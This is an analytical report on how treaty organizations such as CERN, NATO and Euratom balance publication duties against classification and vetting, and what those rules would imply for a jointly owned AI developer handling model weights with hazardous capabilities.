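# Openness and secrecy in treaty-based technical organizations, and what they imply for a jointly owned AI developer

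## What is the conflict between openness and secrecy in a treaty organization?

A treaty organization is a body that states create by agreement, with its own legal personality, staff and governing council. Examples include CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border; NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states; and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which European Union members cooperate on nuclear energy. Each handles technical knowledge that belongs in some sense to several states, and each has had to decide how much of it outsiders may see. CERN publishes its results. NATO restricts even its routine papers to official use. Euratom shares technical information among its members and their companies, but it can restrict access to some of it.

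The same choice would face a joint AI developer, a body that several states own and oversee and that trains advanced AI models. None yet exists at the frontier of the technology. In December 2026, European states agreed to found a joint frontier lab. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents the lab as a home for open science, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

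### Who runs a treaty organization

In 2011, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted a standard definition of an international organization. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), an unofficial copy of the Commission's text, defines it as an organization established by a treaty or another instrument under international law and possessing "its own international legal personality". With legal personality, the organization itself can sign contracts, own buildings and go to court, and it is responsible for its own wrongs.

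Member states govern through a council. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member sends up to two delegates and has one vote. Contributions are based on national income, so a rich member pays more than a poor one for the same vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. Approving a new programme or choosing a Director-General needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new state needs the agreement of all members.

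NATO's council works by consensus, so one government's objection is enough to block a decision. In the covering note to a policy paper, *The Management of Non-Classified NATO Information*, which NATO (2002) later made public, Secretary General George Robertson told the members that he would take the policy as agreed unless he heard otherwise by 17:30 on 23 July 2002. CERN decides most matters by majority vote, so a single government usually cannot block them.

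The staff, or secretariat, do the work between council meetings. CERN's Director-General is its chief executive and legal representative, and attends the Council without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may seek or receive instructions from any government, and the members have promised not to try to influence them.

A host state, on whose territory an organization's premises or data centres stand, has power that no voting rule captures, because its police control the surrounding area and its grid supplies the electricity. CERN has two hosts, Switzerland and France. Founders therefore ask for immunities. Under CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), public authorities may not enter the premises without the Director-General's express consent, though they may presume consent in a fire or similar emergency. The archives are inviolable, as is every document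 "in whatever form" that CERN holds or owns, wherever it is. That wording would plausibly cover files on a server in another member's territory. States that have joined the protocol may not requisition or confiscate CERN's property, and their courts may not hear most claims about its official activities unless the Council waives immunity.

This protection has a gap, because Article 15 of the protocol preserves each state's right to take precautions in the interest of its own security. Where practicable, the state should first approach CERN and agree on measures that protect the organization's interests, and CERN must cooperate. If the protocol conflicts with a separate agreement between CERN and a host state, the separate agreement prevails. These provisions matter little to a laboratory with few secrets, but a host government that believed a dangerous AI model was running in a data centre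 on its soil would have at least an argument for stepping in.

Immunity is also only a legal barrier. It restrains governments that have accepted it but does not stop a thief or a foreign agent on the staff. States use a secrecy system to guard against those threats.

### How states keep shared secrets

Classified information is information that an authority has marked as needing protection against unauthorized disclosure. The marking states the level of protection, called the grading. NATO has four gradings, from lowest to highest: NATO Restricted, NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret.

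Suppose one member's air force discovers how an enemy could jam a radar that several allies use. It writes a report, marks it NATO Secret and shares it. An engineer in another member state who wants to read the report needs a security clearance, which is a decision that a person may see classified information, made after a background check called vetting. Her country's national security authority decides whether to grant it. Every member has such an office, which clears the country's nationals and protects shared secrets on its territory. Under the need-to-know rule, she must also need the report for her duties. She may read it because she repairs the radar, but a colleague who has the same clearance and buys aviation fuel may not. Years later the allies scrap the radar and the report becomes harmless, but it stays classified until someone formally removes its grading, which is called declassification.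 Under the originator control rule, the air force that wrote the report decides whether to do so.

One member government set the classification level, and another decided who had clearance. NATO's own staff made neither decision. An organization can run a large secrecy system while its members make most of the decisions in it.

Information can also be kept from the public without being classified. NATO sorts its non-classified papers into two groups. Papers from everyday business are marked NATO Unclassified, and only people who need them for official NATO purposes may have them. Computer systems that hold them must limit access to those with a need-to-know. The other group consists of papers that officials have reviewed and found fit for the public. So even an unclassified NATO document stays closed to the public until somebody decides to release it.

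### Four questions that people run together

Discussions of international laboratories often treat openness as a single dial, with CERN at one end and NATO at the other. It is more useful to ask four things about any such body:

1. May it do military work?
2. Must it publish its results?
3. Must it hide some information?
4. Who decides what to publish and what to hide?

Whether a treaty organization does military work and whether it publishes its results are separate questions, although CERN's founders addressed both in one sentence of Article II. A military body could publish its basic research, and a strictly civil one could discover something that would be unwise to publish.

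Euratom illustrates the conflict because it is a civil body with a secrecy system. Under the consolidated treaty that the EU (2016) published, its task is to help nuclear industries grow quickly, partly by spreading technical information. Article 11 requires the European Commission, which runs Euratom's research, to publish the research programmes and regular progress reports. The findings are shared less widely. Article 13 requires the Commission to pass information to member states, persons and "undertakings" (roughly, businesses and institutes), but allows it to make them keep that information confidential. Under Article 12, when the Commission licenses an invention, the terms can require the licensee to keep the accompanying information as a trade secret. Article 24 provides secrecy gradings for research whose disclosure could harm a member's defence interests.

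| | CERN | Euratom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military work? | No | Its task is civil, but its rules allow for members' defence interests | Yes, as a military alliance |
| Duty to publish? | Yes, for experimental and theoretical results | Yes for programmes and progress reports; much else goes to members and companies, sometimes in confidence | No general duty; papers need a decision before release |
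| Duty to hide? | The convention sets up no gradings, though a member may withhold its own information on security grounds | Yes, for research information that could harm a member's defence interests | Yes, in four gradings, with further limits on unclassified papers |
| Who decides? | The Council sets policy; each state decides what it withholds | The Commission grades provisionally, then the highest grading that any member requests applies | Whoever supplied or created the information |

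The last row strongly affects what the others mean in practice. At Euratom, a single government can keep a file classified even when every other member would release it. CERN's convention gives no member a comparable power over the laboratory's own results. Two organizations with identical lists of what counts as dangerous could release very different material if one requires a majority to keep information secret and the other lets a single member decide.

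Confidentiality and classification also guard against different losses. A company that keeps Euratom's information as a trade secret is protecting commercial value, whereas a defence grading is meant to prevent the harm a hostile reader might do. A joint AI developer would probably hold both kinds of material, and if its charter called both "confidential", its managers would be tempted to hide ordinary commercial matters behind a security label.

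### Why a joint AI developer faces both dangers

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. A hazardous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as finding exploitable software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon.

Such a capability can come from civilian research. Programmers who repair software flaws and attackers who exploit them both have to find the flaws first, so a model that is good at finding flaws for repair will also be useful for attacks. A developer whose charter copied CERN's ban on military work would therefore still hold much of the same dangerous material, even though it was produced for peaceful purposes.

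A duty to publish is riskier for an AI developer than for a physics laboratory. A paper about a new particle lets other physicists check a measurement, and a reader with bad intentions gains little from it without an accelerator. A model's weights, however, are the working product. If the developer had to publish them, the result would be an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and a later council vote could not recall the copies. If testers discovered a hazardous capability a month after publication, it would be too late to keep the weights secret.

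A publication requirement in the developer's founding treaty would also be a weak defense against a claim by an injured outside state. Article 32 in the Centre for International Law text bars an organization from relying on its internal rules to justify failing to make good an international wrong. These are draft articles, not a treaty in force, and a claimant would still have to show that releasing the model broke an obligation that bound the organization.

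The obvious remedy is to keep dangerous models secret, which involves a state's security services (its intelligence, counter-intelligence and vetting agencies). Vetting an engineer properly requires checking criminal records, debts and foreign contacts, but a treaty organization has no police force and keeps no population records. It can buy safes, encryption equipment and guarded rooms, although it may need expert help to judge whether the equipment is sound. Counter-intelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, is harder to buy because it depends on knowing what hostile services are doing. Governments collect that information themselves and share it sparingly.

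Members would bring very unequal resources to this work. If one of them has by far the strongest security services, the others have good reason to accept its help, and it may come to control the organization without ever winning a vote. Its officials could keep a particular researcher away from the most important model by objecting to the researcher's clearance, or persuade the Director-General to suspend a project by warning of a spy. The warning might be true, but the other members would struggle to tell, because the evidence would probably be classified too and the state that collected it would decide who could read it.

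CERN's sensible rule that staff take no instructions from governments would not solve this problem, because a government that influences who is admitted has less need to instruct the staff. If states lent security officers to the developer, there would also be a question of who is responsible for the officers' conduct. Under Article 7 of the draft articles, an organization is responsible for the conduct of a state organ placed at its disposal if it exercises "effective control" over that conduct. Officers who worked in the developer's building, perhaps guarding the model weights, but still took orders from their home governments would not meet that test.

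## What does CERN's founding treaty require, and what does it leave open?

CERN has managed without borrowed security officers partly because its founders gave it little that needed to be kept secret. The first paragraph of Article II of the 1953 convention limits what the laboratory may study, bars it from military work and requires it to release its results. These commitments are relevant to a joint AI developer because proposals for one often use CERN's name.

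### The wording of Article II

The members agree to collaborate in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", meaning research that aims to understand nature rather than develop a product. They may also do research "essentially related thereto", which covers work that fundamental physics depends on, such as building magnets or writing software to sort particle collisions. A second paragraph, in the text CERN has used since 1971, limits this related work by confining the organization to running laboratories for high-energy particle research and sponsoring cooperation in nuclear research. A model that analyses collisions fits easily within these limits, but a general-purpose AI laboratory would not.

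Under its founding treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The English wording could mean only work that armed forces have ordered, but the French is broader. The physicist John Ellis quotes it as "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires" ("refrains from any activity for military purposes") in his chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). The two versions have equal authority under the original treaty. Each restricts work by its purpose, so a discovery made out of curiosity does not break the rule even if an army later finds a use for it.

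CERN's founding treaty requires the results of its "experimental and theoretical work" to be "published or otherwise made generally available". "Otherwise" allows routes besides a journal, such as a public database. "Generally" seems to rule out a hand-picked audience. A British minister understood it that way in July 1953, when he told Parliament that the results would be "publicly available" (Hansard, 1953). The clause sets no deadline, does not define a result and makes no exception for dangerous results.

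These rules bind CERN but not its readers, so a member's defence ministry may use whatever it finds in a CERN paper. CERN shares its results openly, but members may withhold their own information on security grounds. If an AI developer copied both rules, a member's intelligence agency that discovered a dangerous use of the developer's model would have no duty to tell the developer.

### Who interprets the clause, and how members could change it

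The Council interprets Article II from day to day, because it sets policy. Under Article XI of the 1953 text, a dispute between two member states over the meaning goes first to the Council's good offices and then to the International Court of Justice, unless they agree on another method. Only states can use this process. A physicist who believed that CERN was withholding a result could complain, but the convention gives her no procedure for doing so. Two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails in its obligations, but this does little to enforce the duty to publish, which falls on the organization.

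Amending the treaty is slow. The Council recommends a change after at least three months' notice, every member must accept it in writing, and it takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance arrives. One set of amendments, recommended in December 1967, came into force in January 1971. They rewrote the list of machines but left the first paragraph of Article II unchanged.

For a physics laboratory this rigidity is mostly a virtue, since a frightened majority cannot make its work secret. The same rule would cause trouble for a joint AI developer. Its testers might find a hazardous capability in an afternoon, but changing the duty to publish could take three years, and a single member could block the change.

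### Why the founders wanted these terms

In 1950, nuclear physics attracted government money but had a reputation for secrecy. Kowarski (1961), who directed one of the planning groups, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that atomic energy invited "security-mindedness and separatism". The founders therefore chose a neighbouring field, high-energy particle physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to interest governments but far enough away to avoid the taboos on uranium fission.

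The choice of machine followed the same logic. Strasser (2009) explains in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* that choosing an accelerator over a reactor kept the laboratory further from weapons, because a reactor produces plutonium and the kind of accelerator the founders planned does not. The founders first picked a subject with few secrets and then promised openness. An AI developer could imitate them by training only narrow models, such as models for weather or particle physics. If it trained general-purpose models at the frontier, it would be promising openness without first having reduced the danger.

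Switzerland pressed hard for the terms, according to Strasser's account, which draws on Swiss and CERN archives. Some Swiss physicists feared that military relevance would stop them from sharing results and leave them with something like the American national laboratories. The government gave its delegates a non-negotiable condition that the body be open to every European nation, including those of the East, have no secret activities and pursue only scientific and civilian goals. Albert Picot, a Geneva politician on the delegation, wanted the talks kept under UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, because he considered it a "glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets.

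Picot's image explains why the ban on military work and the duty to publish are in the same sentence. Military nuclear research needs secrecy, so when a laboratory publishes its work and keeps no secrets, outsiders can trust that it is civilian and is obeying the ban. A civil AI developer that had to hide some of its work would lose this easy way of proving that it is civil, and its members and neighbours would need another way to check.

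Switzerland's motives were partly political, since an open laboratory in Geneva supported its claim to neutrality at a time when critics doubted it. The government objected only to military research with other countries, and Strasser notes that Switzerland had an atomic bomb programme of its own.

It is less certain how much of the wording came from Switzerland. The Swiss Academy of Sciences' *CERN and Switzerland* (SCNAT, 2024) credits "Swiss demand" for the non-military and publication terms, and links them to arguments officials made before a referendum in Geneva. On 28 June 1953, voters there rejected an initiative to keep the laboratory out of the canton by more than two to one, according to geneve-int.ch's *CERN*. But the states signed the convention three days later, and Kowarski reports that the Council was discussing a draft that March. Swiss pressure from 1951 onwards probably shaped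 the text, as did the scientists, most of whom wanted the same thing.

### What the United States gained from an open laboratory

Openness also suited the United States, which never joined CERN. At a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional research centres, with the State Department's authorization. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, argues that the proposal advanced American science and foreign policy as well as European physics.

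Part of the gain was scientific. Alan Waterman, director of the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that Americans had perfected radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin by building on foreign research to which they had ready access. American physicists were also returning to weapons laboratories to work on the hydrogen bomb, so it was useful to have Europeans doing basic physics in the open. The gain was also diplomatic, because a joint laboratory would bring West German physicists back into European science while limiting their work there to non-military research.

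Krige's third claim is that a laboratory where Europe's best physicists freely discussed their latest work would be a good place for American scientists to gather intelligence. In 1950, a State Department panel that included Rabi and was chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner reported on science and foreign relations. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the report's classified appendix, which recommended that qualified American scientists gather intelligence informally and without raising suspicion. They were to read foreign publications closely and cultivate contacts at international meetings, including UNESCO's.

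The same article describes openness working as an inspection system. From 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission supplied radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories. Recipients had to report on their work every six months, publish it openly where possible and admit qualified visiting scientists of any nationality. The commissioners who favoured the scheme also expected the United States to "profit more quickly and more fully than any other nation" from the published findings, because its technology was more advanced.

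Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, objected that this history gave Rabi too large a part, because Rabi's declaration essentially summarized earlier European initiatives (Schopper 2005, *CERN's Early History Revisited*). Krige (2005), under the same title, replied that he wanted to show where CERN fitted into Rabi's and the State Department's plans for postwar Europe, not to assign credit. The evidence establishes little more than what American officials hoped to gain, and the 2004 article describes no particular intelligence operation at CERN.

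The commissioners' expectation could be correct even without spying, because whoever has the most laboratories and engineers gets the most out of published results. Publishing model weights would probably have a similar effect. A small member state could download them on the same day as a large one, but the state with the most data centres could run far more copies.

### What CERN publishes in practice

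Ellis reports that CERN insists on publishing all its research under open-access rules, so that anyone can read it without paying. It has recently extended the principle to infrastructure, software and hardware. This openness goes back at least to 1961, when a notice in a report by Kowarski made any patentable invention described there available for free use by research institutes and manufacturers. The notice also reserved CERN's right to oppose any user who tried to patent such an invention.

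Article II still allows much material to go unpublished. CERN stores around an exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data from the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest accelerator. Physicists derive results from these data, but on a plain reading the duty to publish results does not cover the data themselves, calibration files or unfinished analyses. Article II also sets no deadline, so a team may keep data to itself while it works on them. A company's trade secrets are not results of CERN's own work, so a supplier can presumably keep its designs confidential. It is less clear whether the duty covers joint work with a company.

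CERN applies the military ban mainly by choosing its partners. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries conduct most of the projects it hosts, and its agreements with non-member countries limit the results to non-military use. Ellis recalls that talks with one prospective partner ended after its researchers revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN turned away another institute after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some partner institutes do both military and civilian research, but fences divide their campuses, and only groups on the civilian side may work with CERN. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly check whether every visitor respects the rule.

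The ban covers everything CERN does, including its growing use of AI. On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that builds open-weight models. They plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated proton collisions to reconstruct collisions, identify particles and flag unexpected signals. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partnership would advance AI capabilities that can serve all physicists "and be shared". The announcement does not mention weights or a licence, and Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that the partners disclosed no timeline or budget.

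CERN will have to decide whether model weights it trained jointly with a company are among the results that Article II obliges it to release. The decision is not urgent, because a model that recognizes particle tracks poses very little risk, but it will be the closest precedent available to a joint AI developer.

### Open results, selective membership

The founders never agreed on which countries should be allowed to join. Switzerland wanted Eastern Europe to be eligible, French and Italian delegates privately wanted only Western members, and Britain wanted to admit the Commonwealth and the United States. No Eastern European country answered UNESCO's invitation to the founding conference. The compromise let any country apply but gave every existing member a veto over new members. Strasser quotes Krige's view that this compromise "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality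 of exclusivity".

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the arrangement seventy years later. Russia was an observer, not a member, and its institutes worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how that cooperation broke down. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their author lists, and that December the Council decided not to renew the agreement. As it had announced, CERN ended all relations with institutions in Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with those in Russia on 30 November 2024.

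The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, is an international organization in its own right, although it is located in Russia. Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reported in 2022 that the Council would review JINR's agreement with CERN separately. The Council later chose not to terminate the agreement, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a notice for visiting researchers, but the restrictions it had placed on JINR in March 2022 remained. JINR's separate legal status probably helped it keep the agreement.

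Altmann and colleagues condemn the exclusions. They write that CERN excluded no country during the Cold War, and that when it cut off Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, it was carrying out a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council. They fear that some of the physicists CERN shut out will now turn to military research. In its June 2022 statement, CERN's Council also appealed to the laboratory's founding purpose of bringing nations together for "the peaceful pursuit of science".

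Article II does not settle this argument, because it governs results, not access. A physicist in Moscow can still read CERN's open-access papers, but her institute has lost its part in the experiments, and with it the unpublished data and the credit. Those losses would matter more in frontier AI, because so much of the value lies in the computers, the model and the unwritten skill of the people who train the model.

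### The argument over civil clauses

A civil clause is a commitment by a university or laboratory to do only civilian, peaceful research. The first German one dates from 1946, when the Technical University of Berlin opened and the Allied occupation authorities banned military research there. The institution had helped to develop the V2 rocket. More than 70 German universities and institutes now have civil clauses. The clauses have come under pressure since 2024, when the European Commission called for more support for dual-use research, which has both civil and military applications.

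Altmann and colleagues wrote for the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who want to keep the clauses. Their main argument is that the clauses help build trust. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States, and Ellis believes that avoiding any association with military research played a key part in this. Military work brings confidentiality rules that shut out foreign colleagues, and it can make a laboratory a target. Alexander Glazov of DESY, a physics research centre in Hamburg, worries about cyberattacks, pressure on employees and, in a war, strikes on a site inside a large city. He adds that many physicists took their jobs on the understanding that their work would not be used in weapons.

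Critics object that a clause about the purpose of research cannot control how the resulting knowledge is used later. Germany's national academy of sciences and its main research funder have a joint committee on security-relevant research, which considers civil clauses insufficient for dual-use problems and warns that some may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. Jürgen Scheffran, a contributor to the paper who favours the clauses, grants that they cannot prevent civilian research from having military relevance. He values them for raising the barrier to military work and proposes studying each technology to find where civil and military development diverge.

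For particle physics the defenders seem to me to have the stronger case, because that point usually comes long before anything resembling a weapon.

 In AI it may come only after the dangerous capability already exists, as with the search for software flaws.

### Applying Article II to a dangerous model

Suppose a joint AI developer copied Article II, replacing "nuclear research" with "AI research", and then trained a model that could find exploitable flaws in widely used software.

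The developer's lawyers would first have to decide whether the model weights are a "result". They could compare the weights to an accelerator, since CERN publishes what it learns with its machines but has no duty to hand them over. Ellis's remark that CERN extended its openness to software also suggests that the treaty alone does not require software to be open. But weights are what a training experiment produces, and anyone who holds them can copy them at almost no cost. The treaty's wording slightly favours keeping the weights private, but Picot's glass house favours releasing them, and a court could rule either way.

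Even if the developer won that argument, it might still have to publish sensitive material. A test report is plainly a result of experimental work. If the testers wrote down which flaws the model found and how they got it to find them, the duty to publish would cover their report more clearly than it covers the weights. It would probably also cover the training method, which could help a well-funded reader build a similar model. National law might conflict with this duty. EU export controls cover sensitive technology in emails and international publications, and Agustín Sabio-Vera, another contributor to the Science4Peace paper, finds their exemption for basic research vague. A treaty could therefore require a European developer to publish material that it could not legally release without a licence.

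Some forms of restricted access might satisfy the clause. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers and let anyone send the model questions, it could argue that the model was "generally available". That argument fails if the weights count as the result, because nobody outside could examine or alter them. Giving access only to vetted security researchers would fall short on either reading, since they are a hand-picked audience. Delay is easier to defend because the text sets no deadline. The developer could hold back a report on software flaws until the software's makers had repaired them, but withholding it indefinitely would look like a breach.

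Defensive cyber research can be civilian or military, depending on its purpose. Repairing a hospital's software is civilian work, but protecting an army's network is military work, because neither the English nor the French wording makes an exception for defence. Repairing an operating system that hospitals and armies both use should be allowed, as long as the developer is not doing it for the army. Whether the developer can lawfully use its model to find a particular flaw could therefore depend on the client.

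The ban also mentions only military work. A civilian intelligence agency that wanted the model's help to break into foreign networks could argue that its requirements were not military. CERN's wording does not clearly exclude such agencies, so founders who feared one member's security services would have to name those services in the charter.

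## How does Euratom classify research that its members share?

Euratom's founders chose the branch of physics that CERN's founders had avoided in favor of one with few secrets. In 1957, Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed to build up a nuclear industry together. The reactors and fuel plants such an industry needs can also produce material for bombs, so their treaty combines a duty to spread knowledge with a secrecy system that can suspend that duty.

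### When the duty to share stops

In the treaty text that the EU published, Article 24 suspends the Commission's duties under Articles 12 and 13, to license inventions and pass on findings, for information that has a security grading. Some sharing can continue, as long as the recipients observe the security measures for that grading:

- The Commission may send the information to a Joint Undertaking, a shared venture that members set up under the treaty, or to a company through the state where the company operates.
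- A member state may pass research findings to a company on its own territory if it notifies the Commission.
- A member state may require the Commission to license an invention, either for its own needs or for those of a person or company on its territory.

A government that meets the security conditions has a right to a licence, so the Commission cannot refuse its request. This makes it harder for a member to use secrecy for commercial advantage. If France obtained a defence grading for a new reactor fuel, the details would stay out of the journals, but the Dutch government could still get a licence for a Dutch fuel company. The company has no such right itself, so it would depend on its government to ask. The right covers only inventions that Euratom can license, not everything in a laboratory's files.

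### How one member can set the grading

Article 24 applies to information that Euratom gains from its own research programme and whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of at least one member. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission decides that a finding could cause such harm and gives it a provisional grading.
2. It sends the finding to every member state at once, and they must all protect it at that grading.
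3. Each state has three months to tell the Commission whether it wants to keep the grading, change it or declassify the finding.
4. At the end of the three months, the highest grading that any state has requested applies.
5. From then on, only the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, can change or remove the grading, and it must act unanimously.

Suppose that in 1960 Euratom's scientists discover a cheaper way to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Commission provisionally grades the method Restricted, the lowest level. Five of the six members ask to release it, but France asks for Top Secret. Under Article 24, the method becomes Top Secret in all six countries, although a majority vote would have made it public. The Commission can only notify them of the grading.

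Belgium can ask the Council to reconsider at any time. France votes there too, so the method stays Top Secret until France agrees to a change, even a reduction to Secret. Article 24 does not require France to explain what harm it fears, sets no expiry date for the classification, and gives the other five members no procedure for testing France's claim.

This rule has a reasonable justification. If a disclosure would harm only France, perhaps the other five governments should not be able to outvote it, and without such protection France might keep its best scientists out of the programme. But the rule becomes more restrictive as membership grows, because it becomes likelier that at least one member will ask for secrecy. If each member independently had a 10% chance of asking, at least one of six would ask 47% of the time, and at least one of 27, Euratom's present membership, would ask 94%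 of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments consult each other.

France can keep the method from the public but not from the other five governments, because the Commission sent it to them before asking for their views. Euratom's system protects shared secrets from outsiders but does little to protect them from members. That was tolerable for a report on plutonium chemistry, because a government without a suitable plant could do little with it, but it could be disastrous for an AI developer. If the "information" included the weights of a model with a hazardous capability, a charter that copied Article 24 would require sending them to every member government on the first day. The developer would need a way to tell its members what a model can do without giving them the model.

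France also could not have started the procedure itself, though it could have warned the Commission. If the Commission had seen no danger in the plutonium method, Article 13 would have obliged it to pass the method on, and the three-month period would never have begun. The Council would not have been an obvious remedy either, because its power to apply "another grading" seems to assume that the information already has one. A single member can therefore insist on secrecy only after the Commission has recognized a danger. In an AI developer with the same rule, a great deal would depend on the staff who test the models, because a member could demand secrecy only after they had reported a danger.

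### Patents that a member brings in

Article 25 covers patent applications on nuclear subjects that members report to the Commission. If an application needs protection for defence reasons, the reporting state assigns it a secrecy grading and estimates how long the secrecy will last. The Commission passes the application to the other members, and all of them must protect it at that grading.

When a member state reports a patent application, that state decides its security grading. If Italy reports an application for a reactor part and grades it Restricted, France cannot raise the grading to Top Secret, although it could if Euratom's own researchers had invented the part. The Council could change the grading by unanimous vote, but Italy could block the change. The Commission also needs Italy's consent before it shows the application to companies or Joint Undertakings.

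This is close to originator control, except that Italy may refuse consent only for defence reasons, so it may not lawfully withhold the application just to protect an Italian manufacturer from competition. But Article 25 does not appoint anyone to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

Secrecy can cost an inventor the income from a patented design, and Articles 26 and 27 offer some protection. A state that asked for classification may not prevent the inventor from filing corresponding applications in other member states. For information classified under Article 24, filing outside the Community needs the consent of every member, but a state that doesn't respond within six months counts as having agreed. The state that asked for the secrecy, or had it raised or extended, must compensate the applicant under national law. Euratom itself may not claim compensation. In the plutonium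 example, France would therefore owe Euratom nothing for having a method classified that all six members had paid to develop, so it would have little reason to ask for less secrecy.

### The 1958 regulation

The treaty left the gradings and safeguards to a later law, which the ministers adopted on 31 July 1958. The Council of the European Atomic Energy Community's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) defines four gradings by what unauthorized disclosure would do to the defence interests of one or more members:

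| Grading | Effect of disclosure on defence interests |
|---|---|
| Eura-Top Secret | Extremely serious consequences |
| Eura-Secret | Serious consequences |
| Eura-Confidential | Harm |
| Eura-Restricted | Some effect, but the information needs less protection than Confidential material |

All four tests concern defence. An AI model that helped criminals break into hospital computers might meet none of them, however dangerous it was, unless a member could show that its defence interests were at stake.

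Officials may apply a grading only as far as "strictly necessary", and they must judge each document by its own contents. A harmless note about a secret project can therefore stay unclassified. But copies of a graded document take its grading, and so do documents about research or production based on it. If France gets the plutonium method graded Top Secret, later reports that build on it also become Top Secret without a new request from France.

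The Commission runs a Security Bureau to supervise the system, and each state appoints an official body, in effect its national security authority, to apply the rules on its territory. The Bureau can have the national authorities verify that a laboratory or company is following the rules or, if it considers this necessary, carry out the check itself "in collaboration with" them. A member therefore cannot insist that the others take its word about its own security, but its officials remain involved in the inspection. The regulation sets no penalty for a state whose security arrangements turn out to be poor.

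Many of the safeguards were designed for paper documents. Top Secret documents need a cabinet with a triple combination lock, whose settings must change at least every six months, and travelling officials may not leave classified papers in a hotel safe. If the nature of some information makes these rules unworkable, a security officer must arrange equivalent protection. Euratom would have to rely mainly on that clause if it ever classified an AI model.

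### Who clears the staff

Euratom applies the need-to-know rule and requires an authorization for anything above Restricted. Suppose an Italian chemist joins Euratom's staff and needs to read Eura-Secret reports. The Bureau sends her personal details, including her activities and fixed addresses over the past ten years, to the Italian authorities, who screen her under Italian rules. If she has lived for some time in Belgium, Italy must ask Belgium to take part in the screening and take account of what Belgium finds.

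Italy then sends the Bureau its opinion. If Italy objects, the Bureau must refuse the authorization. Otherwise, the Bureau may grant it, but can still refuse if it sees a serious reason to. If doubts arise later, Italy reviews the case, and the Bureau must suspend the chemist's access if Italy thinks it should.

So each member can veto only its own nationals. If French intelligence officers suspect the chemist, they can send Italy their information, but they cannot block her. This protects the other members from one with a powerful security service, but it also lets a careless state clear someone the others distrust, and only the Bureau can stop it. Even the Bureau's check is absent for national officials and company employees, because the state that screens them also grants the authorization, and all the other members must recognize it.

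The protection would be weaker in an AI developer that drew most of its best researchers from one country, because that country could block any of them.

Euratom also relies on its members to punish leaks. Under Article 194 of the Euratom treaty, staff must keep classified matters secret even after they leave. If someone breaks the rules, the Bureau reports the facts to the member states, and any state concerned can ask the state with jurisdiction to begin proceedings under that article.

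### French weapons and American conditions

The system's focus on individual members' defence interests reflects how much those interests differed. During the negotiations France refused to give up the option of building an atomic bomb, and it tested its first in February 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make such weapons. A finding that was purely industrial for Luxembourg could thus have military value for France, and the highest-grading rule let France join a common programme and still stop its neighbours from publishing such a finding. The rule suited France well, but that does not prove that French negotiators wrote it.

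The United States had the enriched uranium and much of the technology that the six wanted. In April 1956, nearly a year before they signed the treaty, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles what it might offer to encourage European integration. It could allocate at least 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and share technology classified "confidential" for power reactors and for making and reprocessing fuel. It proposed to withhold military reactor designs and the technology for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which American law did not allow it to release. In return, the United States would have access to all the information that the Europeans developed as a result of its help.

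The American officials also considered it "doubtful if a satisfactory security system could be developed" to protect classified information sent to the Community, and they expected any agreement to cover security inspections. A European law with common gradings, vetted staff and checks on members' territory would have been a sensible answer to that doubt. The report shows what worried Washington before the treaty existed, but it is weaker evidence about who shaped the wording. The 1958 regulation also preserves any obligations that Euratom or its members take on in agreements with outside countries, so a supplier could attach stricter terms to its own secrets. An AI developer that depended on another country's chips might have to accept similar conditions.

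It is unclear how much Euratom has used the system. There seems to be no public count of the documents it has graded, and no well-known case of one state imposing a high grading on all the others. The plutonium example therefore shows what the law permits, but it isn't evidence that members have often behaved this way. Members may have agreed on gradings informally, or kept their sensitive work in national laboratories, where Article 24 does not apply.

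### The EU's second system

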